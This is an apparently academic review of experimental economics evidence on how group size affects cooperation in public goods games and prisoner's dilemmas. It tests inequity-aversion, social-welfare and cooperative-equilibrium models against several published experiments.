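In the public goods game, the average contribution rose from 3.92 cents in groups of four to 6.91 cents in groups of forty (p = 0.0002). The standard errors imply a true increase of between about 1.5 and 4.5 cents. At each group size, about a fifth of participants gave only part of their money, so nearly all of the increase came from more people giving everything and fewer giving nothing.

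The evidence from the prisoner's dilemma is weaker. In pairs, 31 of 75 people cooperated, compared with 20 of 78 in groups of eleven. The difference is only just significant (p = 0.04), and the true decline could be anywhere from 1 to 30 percentage points. If one more person in the larger groups had cooperated, p would have been 0.06, and Barcelo and Capraro's result would not have been significant by the usual standard.

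### The models against the results

The table below compares the results with four models. The Fehr-Schmidt row shows the share of Fehr and Schmidt's assumed population who would cooperate if everyone else did. Charness and Rabin did not propose a population, so the rows for their model show the weight a person must put on others to cooperate. The lower that weight, the more people should cooperate. The weights for the full version are calculated for δ = 0.5 and at least one other player cooperating.

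| | Public goods, N = 4 | Public goods, N = 40 | Predicted change | Prisoner's dilemma, N = 2 | Prisoner's dilemma, N = 11 | Predicted change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed | 39% | 69% | (rose) | 41% | 26% | (fell) |
| Fehr-Schmidt | 40% | 40% | none | 70% | 0 | falls |
| One-parameter Charness-Rabin (w needed) | 0.33 | 0.03 | rises | 0.33 | 0.33 | none |
| Full Charness-Rabin (λ needed) | 0.40 | 0.05 | rises | 0.29 | 0.47 | falls |
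| Cooperative equilibrium | 0 | 35% | rises | 50% | 0 | falls |

The Fehr-Schmidt model correctly predicts the direction of the group-size effect only in the prisoner's dilemma, and the one-parameter Charness-Rabin model does so only in the public goods game. The full Charness-Rabin model and the cooperative equilibrium both predict it correctly in both games, so the direction of the effect doesn't distinguish them. The evidence against the one-parameter model is much weaker than the evidence against Fehr-Schmidt because it depends entirely on the small difference in the prisoner's dilemma.

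The cooperative equilibrium is the only one of the four models that predicts rates of cooperation without assuming a distribution of weights across the population. Barcelo and Capraro admit that its predictions are "still quite off" in at least three of the four conditions. They miss by 27 percentage points on average, whereas guessing 50 percent every time would miss by 16. The model does better on the size of the change in the public goods game, where it predicts an increase of 35 points and the observed increase was 30. In the prisoner's dilemma, it predicts a decline of 50 points, but the observed decline was 16.

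Participants were randomly assigned to games, so their choices can also be compared across games, though Barcelo and Capraro did not do this. The one-parameter Charness-Rabin model predicts equal cooperation in the four-player public goods game and both prisoner's dilemmas, because cooperation requires the same weight, 1/3, in each. The rates were 39, 41 and 26 percent, and only the last, from the group of eleven, does not fit the prediction.

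If everyone has the same δ, between 0 and about 0.95, the full model predicts the most cooperation in the forty-player public goods game, followed by the two-player prisoner's dilemma, the four-player public goods game and the eleven-player prisoner's dilemma. Barcelo and Capraro observed this order, although two of the cooperation rates, 41 and 39 percent, are too close to rank. At a δ of 0.95, the value implied by Charness and Rabin's estimates, the model predicts that people cooperate about equally often in the forty-player public goods game and the two-player prisoner's dilemma. They cooperated far more in the group of forty, which suggests that many people care more about the total payoff than those estimates imply.

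The cooperative equilibrium predicts the wrong order for this comparison, with 50 percent cooperation in the pair and 35 percent in the group of forty. This is evidence against the published formula more than against the general idea, because the version that squares the incentive and the risk predicts the right order.

### What the participants expected of others

The Fehr-Schmidt row assumes that each player expects everyone else to cooperate. Barcelo and Capraro didn't ask participants what they expected, but probably few expected full cooperation, since nearly half of those in groups of four contributed nothing.

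The model's predictions depend heavily on the assumption. If participants had correctly expected the cooperation rates that Barcelo and Capraro observed, nobody in Fehr and Schmidt's population would have cooperated in any of the four conditions. A typical fair-minded player in that population cooperates in a pair only if she thinks the chance of defection is below 22 percent, and 59 percent defected. The model would then lose its one success, in the prisoner's dilemma, because it would predict zero cooperation at both group sizes.

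Capraro and Halpern point out that once players have beliefs about how many others will cooperate, Fehr and Schmidt's model makes no clear prediction about group size in the public goods game. Inequity aversion could in principle make contributions rise with group size if people in groups of forty expected more cooperation from one another than people in groups of four did. But at γ = 0.5, nobody in the model contributes if she expects more than a quarter of the others to free ride, and participants in the large groups kept 31 percent of their money. To contribute, they would have had to underestimate free riding, most of them by a wide margin, since the typical limit is 6.25 percent.

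Expectations also affect how well the full Charness-Rabin model fits. With δ at 0.5 and correct expectations, the λ needed to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma is 0.43 for two players and 0.47 for eleven. The fall in cooperation from 41 to 26 percent would require about one person in six to have a λ in that narrow range. With δ at 0.8, the range is wider, from 0.52 to 0.63, which makes the fall easier to explain. The model therefore fits best if people care a good deal about the worst-off player but also give the total payoff enough weight to contribute in large public goods games.

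In *Using the Strategy Method and Elicited Beliefs to Explain Group Size*, Gächter and Marino Fages (2023) asked each participant, before a one-shot public goods game, how much she would give for every possible average contribution by the others. During the game, they also asked how much she expected the others to give. Participants' willingness to give at each average was similar across groups of 3, 9 and 30 and across values of γ. Differences in contributions came mostly from differences in beliefs, and neither contributions nor beliefs rose with group size. The 2015 experiments did not take these measures, so their data cannot show whether people in groups of forty were more willing to give or expected more from others.

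### Exclusions, stakes and wording

Barcelo and Capraro did not report how many people failed the comprehension questions. If the failure rate depended on group size, the people left in small and large groups would not be comparable. But similar numbers passed in both conditions, 62 and 66 in the public goods game and 75 and 78 in the prisoner's dilemma. If roughly equal numbers started in each condition, the failure rates were also similar.

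In the public goods game, women made up 31 percent of those who passed in groups of four and 51 percent in groups of forty, a larger gap than chance usually produces. The gap cannot explain all of the 3-cent rise in contributions, because it would account for only 2 cents even if every woman had given 10 cents and every man nothing.

The first question may also have removed some of the people the theories describe. Someone who feels that others will do whatever she does might answer that giving maximises her own gain, which would have ended the survey for her. Capraro and Halpern's translucent players reason in a similar way. Requiring correct answers ensures that participants understood the payoffs, but it may also select people who, like game theorists, treat others' choices as independent of their own.

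The instructions may also have influenced the results. In the public goods game, the examples showed that free riding on full cooperation would pay 25 cents instead of 20 in a group of four, and 205 cents instead of 200 in a group of forty. The gain is 5 cents in both cases, but people who judge gains in proportion would be less tempted in the large group. None of the four models allows for this. The examples also left out the worst outcome for a contributor, who ends with 5 cents if nobody else gives, whereas participants in the two-player prisoner's dilemma did see that a lone cooperator would end with nothing.

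The amounts at stake were small. Giving everything to the public good cost 5 cents, and cooperating in the prisoner's dilemma cost 10. At the average contributions observed, a participant would earn about 14 cents from the public goods game in a group of four and $1.41 in a group of forty. This difference is unavoidable when γ is constant, but it means the experiment compared a game worth less than the participation fee with one worth almost five times the fee.

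The experiments tested each game at only two group sizes, so they show whether cooperation was higher or lower in the larger group, but not how it changed in between. Contributions might have risen steadily between 4 and 40 players, levelled off at 10, or peaked and then declined.

### Follow-up experiments

The first experiment by Wu and colleagues comes closest to a replication. It also used Mechanical Turk, and it found no effect of group size with γ at 0.4. It compared groups of four and forty, with about 160 participants in each condition, two and a half times as many as Barcelo and Capraro had. Its data are consistent with a change in cooperation between a decline of 10 percentage points and an increase of 5 as groups grew from four to forty. The 2015 data imply an increase of 15 to 45 points, so sampling error is unlikely to explain the disagreement.

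Groups of forty gave similar shares of their money in the two experiments, 66 percent in Wu and colleagues' and 69 percent in Barcelo and Capraro's. But groups of four gave 68 percent in Wu and colleagues' experiment and 39 percent in Barcelo and Capraro's. The lower figure is more typical, since the average contribution was 37.7 percent in a meta-analysis that Wu and colleagues cite. They suspect that uncooperative people were more likely to drop out of their study.

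The stakes were also lower in Wu and colleagues' game. Each token bought a 0.05 percent chance of winning two dollars, so the whole endowment was worth about 2 cents, compared with 10 cents in the 2015 experiment. People may give more freely when giving costs almost nothing. The lower γ is an unlikely explanation, because the full Charness-Rabin model and the cooperative equilibrium both still predict an increase at γ = 0.4.

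Wu and colleagues also ran a version in which the multiplier stayed at 1.6, so γ fell as the group grew, as the benefit to each person does in the prisoner's dilemma. Contributions were 68 percent in groups of four, 55 percent in groups of twenty and 64 percent in groups of forty. Only the drop to 55 percent was significant. Their second experiment used the same multiplier but let participants give only everything or nothing, which is even closer to the prisoner's dilemma. Among participants who played anonymously and without punishment, the odds of cooperating in groups of twenty and forty were 0.88 and 1.02 times the odds in groups of four, and neither ratio differed significantly from 1. These results only weakly support the decline that Barcelo and Capraro found, although the smallest groups in their comparison were pairs and the smallest here had four players.

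Capraro and Barcelo (2015) modified the game in their follow-up, *Group size effect on cooperation in one-shot social dilemmas II. Curvilinear effect*. The 1,195 participants played in groups of twelve different sizes, from 3 to 100, and each could give all or nothing. The payoffs were those of the 2015 public goods game until ten people had contributed, after which further contributions added nothing. Cooperation rose by about 2 percentage points per added player up to groups of fifteen, then fell slowly, by about 15 points in total, up to groups of a hundred.

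The increase supports the 2015 result, since in groups of up to ten the game is the same except that partial contributions are impossible. The evidence for a peak is weaker. A standard test for a curve was not significant, and Capraro and Barcelo then fitted two straight lines that met at the group size with the most cooperation. Choosing the turning point after seeing the data makes a rise and a fall more likely to look significant.

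Pereda, Capraro and Sánchez (2019), in *Group size effects and critical mass in public goods games*, looked for the peak again by having the same people play in groups of eight sizes, from 5 to 40. Contributions stopped adding to the benefit after 10 cooperators in one treatment and after 20 in the other. Cooperation was higher in larger groups, with no peak. About half of the participants who finished defected every time. However, everyone played in the largest group first and the smallest last, in sessions two weeks apart, so a gradual loss of interest in cooperating would look just like an effect of group size.

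### Separating the two surviving models

Only the amount of cooperation can distinguish the full Charness-Rabin model from the cooperative equilibrium. At the 2015 stakes, the Charness-Rabin model allows cooperation among four or more players in the prisoner's dilemma and average contributions above 37 percent in the public goods game, while the cooperative equilibrium rules out both.

The 2015 data already favour the Charness-Rabin model on both points. A quarter of the participants cooperated in groups of eleven, and groups of forty contributed 69 percent, with a standard error of 5 points. Wu and colleagues' results also favour the model. At γ = 0.4, the ceiling is 22 percent, and their participants gave about two thirds of their money at every group size.

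Mistakes could explain only part of the discrepancy. Suppose that some people choose at random and everyone else follows the cooperative equilibrium. About half of the participants would have to choose at random to produce 26 percent cooperation in groups of eleven, although all of them had just answered four questions about the payoffs correctly. No amount of random choice could produce 69 percent in groups of forty, because random contributions average 50 percent.

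Mistakes by purely selfish people cannot explain the results either. In the quantal response equilibrium, a standard model of such mistakes, people choose better-paying options more often but not always. Capraro and Halpern note that this model can never predict more than 50 percent cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma, because defecting always pays more. By the same reasoning, giving nothing should be the most common choice in a public goods game, but in groups of forty, 14 people gave nothing and 40 gave everything.

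This is stronger evidence against the published cooperative equilibrium than for the Charness-Rabin model, which could fit almost any level of cooperation with a suitable distribution of λ and δ. A better test would use games in which each model could clearly fail, such as a prisoner's dilemma with b = 10c. In that game, the cooperative equilibrium predicts that cooperation will fall from 70 percent with four players to 28 percent with eleven. In the Charness-Rabin model with δ at 0.5, the λ needed to cooperate rises only from 0.14 with four players to 0.17 with eleven, and it never exceeds 0.18, however large the group. Cooperation should therefore barely decline unless many people's λ lies in that narrow range.

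A public goods game with γ = 0.25 would be just as informative. The cooperative equilibrium predicts no contributions in groups of fewer than 66 players. In the Charness-Rabin model, again with δ at 0.5, the λ a player needs in order to contribute falls from 0.75 with five players to 0.14 with forty, so contributions should rise well before the group reaches 66.

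## Other evidence on group size

Results from other experiments are more mixed than those from the two in 2015. When γ stays fixed, larger groups tend to contribute more if γ is low and about the same if it is high. When the multiplier stays fixed, cooperation usually falls with group size, but in one large recent experiment it barely fell under conditions where every model predicts a steep decline. Many of these games lasted several rounds, so people could learn as they played, and learning by purely selfish people could produce some of the same patterns.

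### Public goods games with a fixed marginal return

*Group Size Effects in Public Goods Provision* (Isaac and Walker, 1988) compared groups of four and ten, with γ at 0.3 or 0.75. Shank and colleagues report that cooperation rose with group size at the lower γ, but that size had little effect at the higher one. Gächter and Marino Fages instead summarise the experiment as finding no effect of group size when γ was constant. Isaac and Walker themselves emphasised crowding, in which larger groups did worse when γ fell as people joined.

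They adjusted endowments so that full cooperation paid the same in every condition. At a given γ, members of a group of ten therefore started with 40 percent as much money each as members of a group of four. Giving everything cost less in the larger group, which could have raised contributions there for reasons unrelated to the number of players.

Isaac and colleagues later ran groups of up to 100. When γ was 0.3, groups of 40 and 100 came closer to the best possible outcome than groups of 4 and 10, and when γ was 0.75, size had no significant effect, according to *Group Size, Coordination, and the Effectiveness of the Punishment Mechanism*, an early version of the punishment study by Xu and colleagues. The table shows what the two models that fitted the 2015 directions predict at these values.

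| | N = 4 | N = 10 | N = 40 | N = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 0.3: λ needed in the full Charness-Rabin model (δ = 0.5) | 0.74 | 0.38 | 0.11 | 0.05 |
| γ = 0.3: contribution in the cooperative equilibrium | 0 | 0 | 3% | 7% |
| γ = 0.75: λ needed in the full Charness-Rabin model (δ = 0.5) | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| γ = 0.75: contribution in the cooperative equilibrium | 67% | 70% | 71% | 72% |

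The Charness-Rabin model and the cooperative equilibrium both predict that group size matters less at γ = 0.75 than at γ = 0.3. In the Charness-Rabin model, cooperating in a group of four at γ = 0.75 already requires so little concern for others that adding players can lead few more people to cooperate. The cooperative equilibrium also predicts almost no effect of size at γ = 0.75, although the contributions it predicts at γ = 0.3 are implausibly low. The Fehr-Schmidt model predicts no effect at either γ if everyone else cooperates, so it fits only the result at 0.75.

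Weimann and colleagues explain the same pattern by how obvious the gain from cooperating is. They measure this by γ − 1/N, the amount by which the marginal return exceeds the minimum needed for the group to benefit. At γ = 0.3, it rises almost sixfold, from 0.05 in a group of four to 0.29 in a group of a hundred. At γ = 0.75, it rises only from 0.5 to 0.74. They found that contributions increase with this quantity, but not linearly, and the data of Gächter and Marino Fages are largely consistent with this. The explanation concerns what people notice, and it could hold alongside any of the preferences in the models.

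However, Nosenzo, Quercia and Sefton (2015) found that among small groups, cooperation fell with size when γ was high. Pereda and colleagues report that the study found no effect of size at low γ, whereas Gächter and Marino Fages describe that effect as positive. A decline with γ fixed contradicts the Charness-Rabin model and the cooperative equilibrium. The Fehr-Schmidt model allows a decline if players learn who is in their group, because a larger group is more likely to include someone who refuses to contribute.

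Diederich, Goeschl and Waichman (2016) found that larger groups gave more, as Gächter and Marino Fages recount. The share of free riders stayed the same, and the increase came from contributors giving larger amounts. Participants expected a larger share of free riders in larger groups, an expectation that should have lowered contributions in the Fehr-Schmidt model. In the 2015 public goods experiment, by contrast, the increase came mostly from more people giving everything.

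Meta-analyses of the older studies do not settle the question. According to Pereda and colleagues, Zelmer's 2003 meta-analysis of 27 experiments found a mild positive effect of group size. Shank and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of such games that found no statistically significant effect. At the largest scale, another experiment by Pereda and co-authors found no significant difference between groups of 100 and 1,000. That result cannot distinguish between the models, because the λ that Charness and Rabin's model requires is already close to zero at 100.

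### Conditional cooperation in small and large groups

Most people in public goods games are conditional cooperators, meaning they give more when others give more. The models predict different changes in this response as the group grows.

If the others all give the same amount, a player in the Fehr-Schmidt model with β of at least 1 − γ matches them, because giving less would put her ahead and giving more would put her behind. Players with a lower β give nothing. This rule does not depend on N.

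The Charness-Rabin model also predicts that people match others' contributions, but only for a range of λ. Until a person's contribution equals the others', each extra unit she gives raises the lowest payoff. Beyond that point she is the poorest, so she needs a larger λ to keep giving. She matches if her λ is high enough for the first stage but not the second, and gives everything if it is higher. With γ at 0.7 and δ at 0.5, the range for matching is 0.35 to 0.86 in a pair, 0.19 to 0.29 in a group of four, and 0.10 to 0.12 in a group of eight. As the group grows, conditional cooperators should therefore start giving everything, whatever the others do.

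Li and Noussair (2023), in *Conditional cooperation and group size*, ran this comparison with 66 undergraduates at the University of Arizona. Like Gächter and Marino Fages, they asked how much each person would give at every average contribution by the others, using groups of two, four and eight with γ at 0.7. Participants learned nothing about anyone's choices until the end. Conditional cooperators made up 45 percent of participants in groups of two and 48 percent in groups of four and eight. Among those who were conditional cooperators at all three sizes, giving rose by 0.76, 0.78 and 0.80 points respectively for each extra point that the others gave on average. Two thirds of participants kept the same type at all three sizes.

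This stability favours the Fehr-Schmidt rule over a Charness-Rabin model with δ at 0.5. The Charness-Rabin model can also explain it if δ is raised to 0.95, since everyone with a λ above about 0.3 then matches at all three sizes. But the λ needed to contribute then falls only from 0.30 in a pair to 0.25 in a group of eight, so the model loses most of its group-size effect. This value of δ explains conditional cooperation but is hard to reconcile with the large increase that Barcelo and Capraro found.

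Participants also chose a contribution without knowing what the others would give. Out of 20 points, they gave an average of 4.9 in pairs, 6.8 in groups of four and 7.2 in groups of eight. Participants' conditional answers hardly changed with group size, so Li and Noussair infer that conditional cooperators correctly expected others to give more in larger groups. Inequity aversion could produce this increase if expectations rise with group size, but the model does not explain why they would.

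Gächter and Marino Fages asked about expectations directly and found no such increase. In their first study, 936 people played in groups of three or nine, and 81 percent were conditional cooperators. At γ = 0.4, contributions averaged 4.0 out of 10 tokens in groups of three and 4.3 in groups of nine. At γ = 0.8, they averaged 5.0 and 4.9. With δ at 0.5, the Charness-Rabin requirement at γ = 0.4 falls from 0.67 in groups of three to 0.29 in groups of nine, so the small rise in contributions fits that version of the model poorly.

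### Holding the multiplier fixed

Shank and colleagues tested both ways of enlarging a group in one experiment. They compared pairs that had a multiplier of 1.2 or 1.6 with groups of five that had either the same multiplier or the same γ. The 390 participants on Mechanical Turk formed 99 groups and played 31 rounds, keeping or contributing 100 points in each. The table compares the observed cooperation with the models' predictions, using δ = 0.5 for the full Charness-Rabin model.

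| Group | γ | Multiplier | Cooperation | β needed (Fehr-Schmidt) | w needed (one-parameter) | λ needed (full Charness-Rabin) | Cooperative equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair | 0.6 | 1.2 | 35% | 0.40 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Five | 0.24 | 1.2 | 16% | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0 |
| Five | 0.6 | 3 | 60% | 0.40 | 0.17 | 0.24 | 38% |
| Pair | 0.8 | 1.6 | 63% | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.22 | 67% |
| Five | 0.32 | 1.6 | 24% | 0.68 | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0 |
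| Five | 0.8 | 4 | 61% | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 76% |

As groups grew, cooperation fell from 63 to 24 percent with the higher multiplier held fixed and from 35 to 16 percent with the lower one, although the second fall was only marginally significant. With γ held fixed instead, cooperation rose from 35 to 60 percent at the lower γ and did not change significantly at the higher one.

The full Charness-Rabin model ranks these conditions best. Cooperation was between 60 and 63 percent in the three conditions with the lowest requirements, and in the other three it fell as the requirement rose. The Fehr-Schmidt model wrongly predicts the same cooperation in pairs and groups of five at γ = 0.6. The one-parameter Charness-Rabin model ranks the two middling conditions in the wrong order, predicting more cooperation where 24 percent cooperated than where 35 percent did. It does predict less cooperation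 in larger groups at a fixed multiplier here, unlike in the prisoner's dilemma, because a contributor in a public goods game gets back a share of her own contribution, and that share shrinks as the group grows.

Shank and colleagues explained their results with a simulation in which players care about their own payoff, the average payoff of others and the gap between the two. Of 67 combinations of weights, only 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 reproduced the pattern, in a population that also included one-third free riders and some random choices. Because others' payoffs enter as an average, a player with a fixed γ faces the same trade-off between self and others at both sizes. The size effect comes from the equality term, which moves players towards what the rest of the group did in the previous round. Cooperation can therefore rise with group size in a repeated game even when players average others' payoffs,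 though the weights were chosen to fit the same data they explain.

Gächter and Marino Fages found a much smaller decline in contributions in their second study. Its 1,200 participants played one-shot games in groups of three or thirty, with a multiplier of 1.2 or 2.4. At the higher multiplier, γ was 0.8 in groups of three and 0.08 in groups of thirty, yet contributions fell only from 4.7 to 4.1 tokens out of 10. The amount participants expected others to contribute fell by almost exactly as much. At the lower multiplier, contributions fell from 3.8 to 3.6.

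None of the models predicts anything close to this result. At the higher multiplier, the cooperative equilibrium predicts a drop from 73 percent to zero. The Fehr-Schmidt model predicts a drop from 70 percent to zero in the population that Fehr and Schmidt assumed, even if everyone else cooperates. The λ that the Charness-Rabin model requires rises from 0.15 to 0.55. People who try to match what they expect others to give, without weighing what their own gift costs or achieves, would behave much more like these participants.

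Yamagishi's three experiments, as Shank and colleagues describe them, used a fixed multiplier and groups of 2 to 501. Cooperation declined with size, mainly among groups smaller than ten. All the models predict most of the change at small sizes, because γ falls fastest there. With a multiplier of 1.6, γ drops from 0.8 in a pair to 0.16 in a group of ten, and after that it can fall only a little more.

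In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, cooperation can decline as groups grow for a reason that none of these models includes. Grujić and colleagues (2012), in *Three is a crowd in iterated prisoner's dilemmas*, studied groups of two to five, and Capraro and Barcelo list the study among those in which larger groups cooperate less. A player who stops cooperating in a pair punishes only the person who defected, but in a group of five she also punishes three people who may have cooperated, so the threat is less precise and easier to misread. This alone could reduce cooperation in a repeated game, even if concern for others stayed the same.

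### Benefits that level off

Many shared goods stop improving once enough people contribute. In an example from Pereda and colleagues, a hospital that needs 50 litres of blood gains nothing from the fifty-first. One way to model this is to let the total return on a contributed unit grow with group size up to some point and then stay constant.

Take a public goods game in which γ is 0.5 for groups of up to ten. The multiplier then rises to 5. If it stays at 5 for all larger groups, γ becomes 5/N. The Fehr-Schmidt threshold is 0.5 up to ten players and 1 − 5/N after that. The one-parameter Charness-Rabin requirement falls to 0.11 at ten players, then rises according to

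$$w \geq \frac{N-5}{5(N-1)}.$$

| N | Fehr-Schmidt: share willing if all others cooperate | One-parameter Charness-Rabin: w needed | Full Charness-Rabin (δ = 0.5): λ needed | Cooperative equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 40% | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0 |
| 10 | 40% | 0.11 | 0.18 | 26% |
| 12 | 40% | 0.13 | 0.21 | 11% |
| 15 | 0 | 0.14 | 0.24 | 0 |
| 40 | 0 | 0.18 | 0.30 | 0 |
| 100 | 0 | 0.19 | 0.32 | 0 |

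The Fehr-Schmidt model predicts that cooperation stays flat as groups grow and then falls. The other models predict that cooperation peaks at ten players, but they differ greatly in how it declines after that. In the one-parameter version, the required w never exceeds 0.2, so a huge group cooperates as much as a group of six. The cooperative equilibrium drops to zero by fifteen players.

Capraro and Barcelo's experiment on groups of 3 to 100 is close to this game, with the important difference that the benefit stopped growing once ten people had cooperated, whatever the group size. Participants chose between two neutrally labelled options. With Γ cooperators, each cooperator received 5Γ cents and each defector 10 cents more, up to maximums of 50 and 60 cents. Cooperating cost 5 cents if fewer than ten others cooperated. If ten or more did, it cost 10 cents and helped nobody.

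In groups larger than ten, universal cooperation is no longer the best outcome. A group of a hundred earns $50 in total if everyone cooperates, but $59 if exactly ten do. Any ten players can be the cooperators, so there are many best outcomes, and players don't all act alike in any of them. These outcomes violate the symmetry conditions in Barcelo and Capraro's definition of the cooperative equilibrium, so the definition makes no prediction for these groups. Capraro and Barcelo nevertheless cite the model, along with Charness and Rabin's, as predicting a decline in cooperation once groups exceed ten.

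They were puzzled that cooperation peaked at fifteen players instead of ten. The difference between the two sizes was marginal (p = 0.059), and they suggested that it might be a false positive or might come from people who cooperate only when few others do. A simpler explanation is that what matters is the number of cooperators, and if about half of people cooperate, a group of fifteen rarely has more than ten cooperators.

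To see this, let P be the probability that fewer than ten of the others cooperate. A cooperator then gives up 5 cents with probability P and 10 cents otherwise, and gives each other player 5 cents only in the first case. In the one-parameter Charness-Rabin model she cooperates if

$$w \geq \frac{2-P}{(N-1)P}.$$

If she expects each of the others to cooperate with probability 0.5, the requirement is 0.111 in a group of ten, 0.084 in a group of fourteen and 0.086 in a group of fifteen. It rises to 0.16 at twenty players and 0.50 at twenty-five, and exceeds 1 at thirty. Concern for the total payoff thus predicts that cooperation peaks in groups of around fifteen.

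The slow decline afterwards, of only about 15 percentage points, is harder to explain. If everyone had a w of 0.2 and correctly anticipated how often others cooperate, about 67 percent would cooperate in groups of fifteen, 30 percent in groups of forty and 14 percent in groups of a hundred. Capraro and Barcelo asked no comprehension questions, so some of the cooperation in large groups may be random choice. They correctly argue that random choice at a constant rate would flatten the curve and could not create it, but this flattening could make a steep decline look gradual.

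Pereda and colleagues found no peak, but this is weaker evidence against the idea than it appears. In groups of thirty, 19 percent of participants cooperated when the benefit stopped rising at ten cooperators, and 22 percent when it stopped rising at twenty. Each group therefore had about six cooperators, well below either limit. For players who anticipated this, the game was an ordinary public goods game with γ at 0.5. Concern for the total payoff would then predict both findings, that cooperation rose with N and that the limit had no effect.

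The rise was modest, with the estimated odds of cooperating about 1.8 times higher in groups of forty than in groups of five. Only 107 of the 200 people recruited completed all eight sessions, although those who dropped out had cooperated at similar rates. The payment scheme may have discouraged cooperation, because the top-scoring quarter of participants entered a lottery for 50 euros, which gave everyone a reason to outscore others.

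### Learning by selfish players

Contributions usually start near half the endowment and decline as a game repeats. One explanation is that conditional cooperators become discouraged when others give less than they hoped. In *Payoff-based learning best explains the rate of decline in cooperation*, Burton-Chellew and West argue instead that many people begin confused about what pays and gradually learn that contributing loses money.

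Learning from one's own payoffs is harder when those payoffs depend mostly on what others do. Burton-Chellew and West measure a player's influence as the share of her possible range of payoffs that she controls:

$$i = \frac{1-\gamma}{(1-\gamma) + \gamma(N-1)}.$$

With three players and γ = 0.4, influence is 43 percent. It falls to 12 percent with twelve players and the same γ, and to 11 percent with three players and γ = 0.8. Confused players should therefore learn more slowly and keep contributing longer when N or γ is high.

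To test whether people learn this way, they had 216 participants put coins into a "black box" for 16 rounds and see what came back. Participants did not know that other people's coins affected the result, so concern for others could not have motivated them. With influence at 43 percent, contributions fell from 46 to 15 percent of the coins. In the two low-influence conditions, contributions ended just above 50 percent. Low influence does not stop learning entirely, however. In a follow-up experiment, *The Black Box as a Control for Payoff-Based Learning in Economic Games*, people still learned to contribute less with twelve players or with γ at 0.8.

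Burton-Chellew and West collected 237 published public goods games with 17,940 participants. Contributions started at 49 percent on average and fell by 2.4 percentage points per round. They fell more slowly in larger groups and at higher γ, and influence predicted the decline better than any of the social motives they tested. Influence mattered less in the 27 games where players could see what each groupmate earned, as we would expect if players could learn from others instead.

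This account explains the older group-size results about as well as Charness and Rabin's model does. At γ = 0.3, influence falls from 44 percent in a group of four to 6 percent in a group of forty. At γ = 0.75, it is only 10 percent in a group of four. Selfish learners would therefore keep contributing longer in large groups when γ is 0.3, but group size would matter little when γ is 0.75. Isaac and colleagues found this pattern.

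The overlap arises because cooperating requires more altruism in games where influence is higher. With κ = 1 − γ and m = γ, influence equals τ/(1 + τ), where τ = κ/((N−1)m) is the weight w that a person needs to cooperate in the one-parameter Charness-Rabin model. Burton-Chellew and West tested a motive based on the total benefit to others, γ(N−1), and it fitted worse. But an altruist compares that benefit with the cost, and the ratio of cost to benefit, τ, ranks games in the same order as influence. Their regressions therefore cannot fully separate selfish learners from a mixed population in which only the less altruistic learn to stop cooperating.

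Other evidence for confusion does not have this problem. In ten games with γ above 1, where contributing everything was best for both the player and the group, participants began by contributing only 66 percent. Altruism cannot explain why they held back. But learning cannot explain differences in one-shot games, because participants have had no chance to learn. It therefore cannot explain the increase in the 2015 public goods experiment or the one that Li and Noussair observed.

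### Whether inequity aversion predicts the same decline everywhere

According to Burton-Chellew and West, inequity aversion implies that contributions decline at the same rate whatever N and γ are, because the payoff gap between a free rider and a contributor does not depend on either. They also assume that the proportions of conditional cooperators and free riders do not vary, because otherwise the idea of stable types would be meaningless.

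The assumption does not fit Fehr and Schmidt's model, in which the stable trait is β and whether a person with a given β cooperates conditionally depends on γ. In the population Fehr and Schmidt assumed, 70 percent would cooperate if everyone else did at γ = 0.75, and nobody would at γ = 0.3. Cooperators also tolerate more free riders when γ is high. The model therefore predicts a slower decline at higher γ, as the learning account does.

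With γ fixed, group size N doesn't change anyone's threshold, but it changes the mix of people a player is likely to meet. Inequity aversion can therefore make contributions in large groups decline more slowly or more quickly, depending on whether the share of free riders in the population is below the share cooperators will tolerate.

Group size N can change what inequity aversion predicts, but this only partly reconciles the theory with the evidence. Inequity aversion can explain the slower decline that Burton-Chellew and West found in larger groups only if free riders are rare, and Fehr and Schmidt's population implies far too many, 60 percent at γ = 0.5. The learning account can explain the slower decline without this condition.

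Neither side can assume that players' types stay fixed over many rounds. Andreozzi, Ploner and Saral (2020), in *The stability of conditional cooperation*, studied how types change as a game repeats, and Li and Noussair summarise the result as a fall in conditional cooperators and a rise in free riders. Outside the laboratory, Sabin, Klinowski and Reed-Tsochas (2026), in *Punctuated decline of human cooperation*, followed borrowers in Sierra Leone for five years. Group members lost access to future credit unless the whole group repaid its loan. A key source of the long-term decline in cooperation was irrational behaviour that changed over time, rather than progress towards rational play. The study did not concern group size, but it gives reason to doubt that learning explains every decline.

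### Altruism combined with error

Goeree, Holt and Laury (2002), in *Private costs and public benefits*, combined altruism and noisy choice in one model instead of treating them as rivals. The idea is that people care somewhat about others and also make mistakes, which are rarer when they cost more. For a choice between contributing everything and nothing, a standard version gives the probability of contributing as

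$$\frac{1}{1 + \exp\big[(\kappa - w(N-1)m)/\mu\big]},$$

where μ measures how noisy choices are. If w is zero, only the cost κ matters, so contributions do not depend on N when γ is fixed. If w is positive, they rise with N. Varying the number of beneficiaries while holding the private cost constant therefore separates concern for others from error.

Barcelo and Capraro's public goods experiment did this. If we treat their average contributions of 39 and 69 percent as probabilities, the formula fits both with a w of 0.063 and a μ of about 9 cents. This w means that a person values a stranger's dollar at about six cents, far below the w of 1/3 that the model without noise requires for contributing in a group of four. With noise, weak altruism can produce a gradual rise in contributions.

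With the same two numbers, the formula predicts 29 percent cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma at both group sizes. This is close to the 26 percent observed in groups of eleven, but about two standard errors below the 41 percent observed in pairs. Like the one-parameter Charness-Rabin model it builds on, the formula cannot produce a decline in cooperation in this game as groups grow.

The formula does better at reconciling that experiment with Wu and colleagues' failure to find a group-size effect. Contributing cost only 1.2 cents in their game. With stakes so small, noise outweighs both the cost of giving and the benefit to others, and the formula predicts a rise of only 5 percentage points, from 47 percent in groups of four to 52 percent in groups of forty. Their data are only just consistent with a rise of that size, although their participants gave about two thirds of their money, more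 than the formula predicts for either group size.
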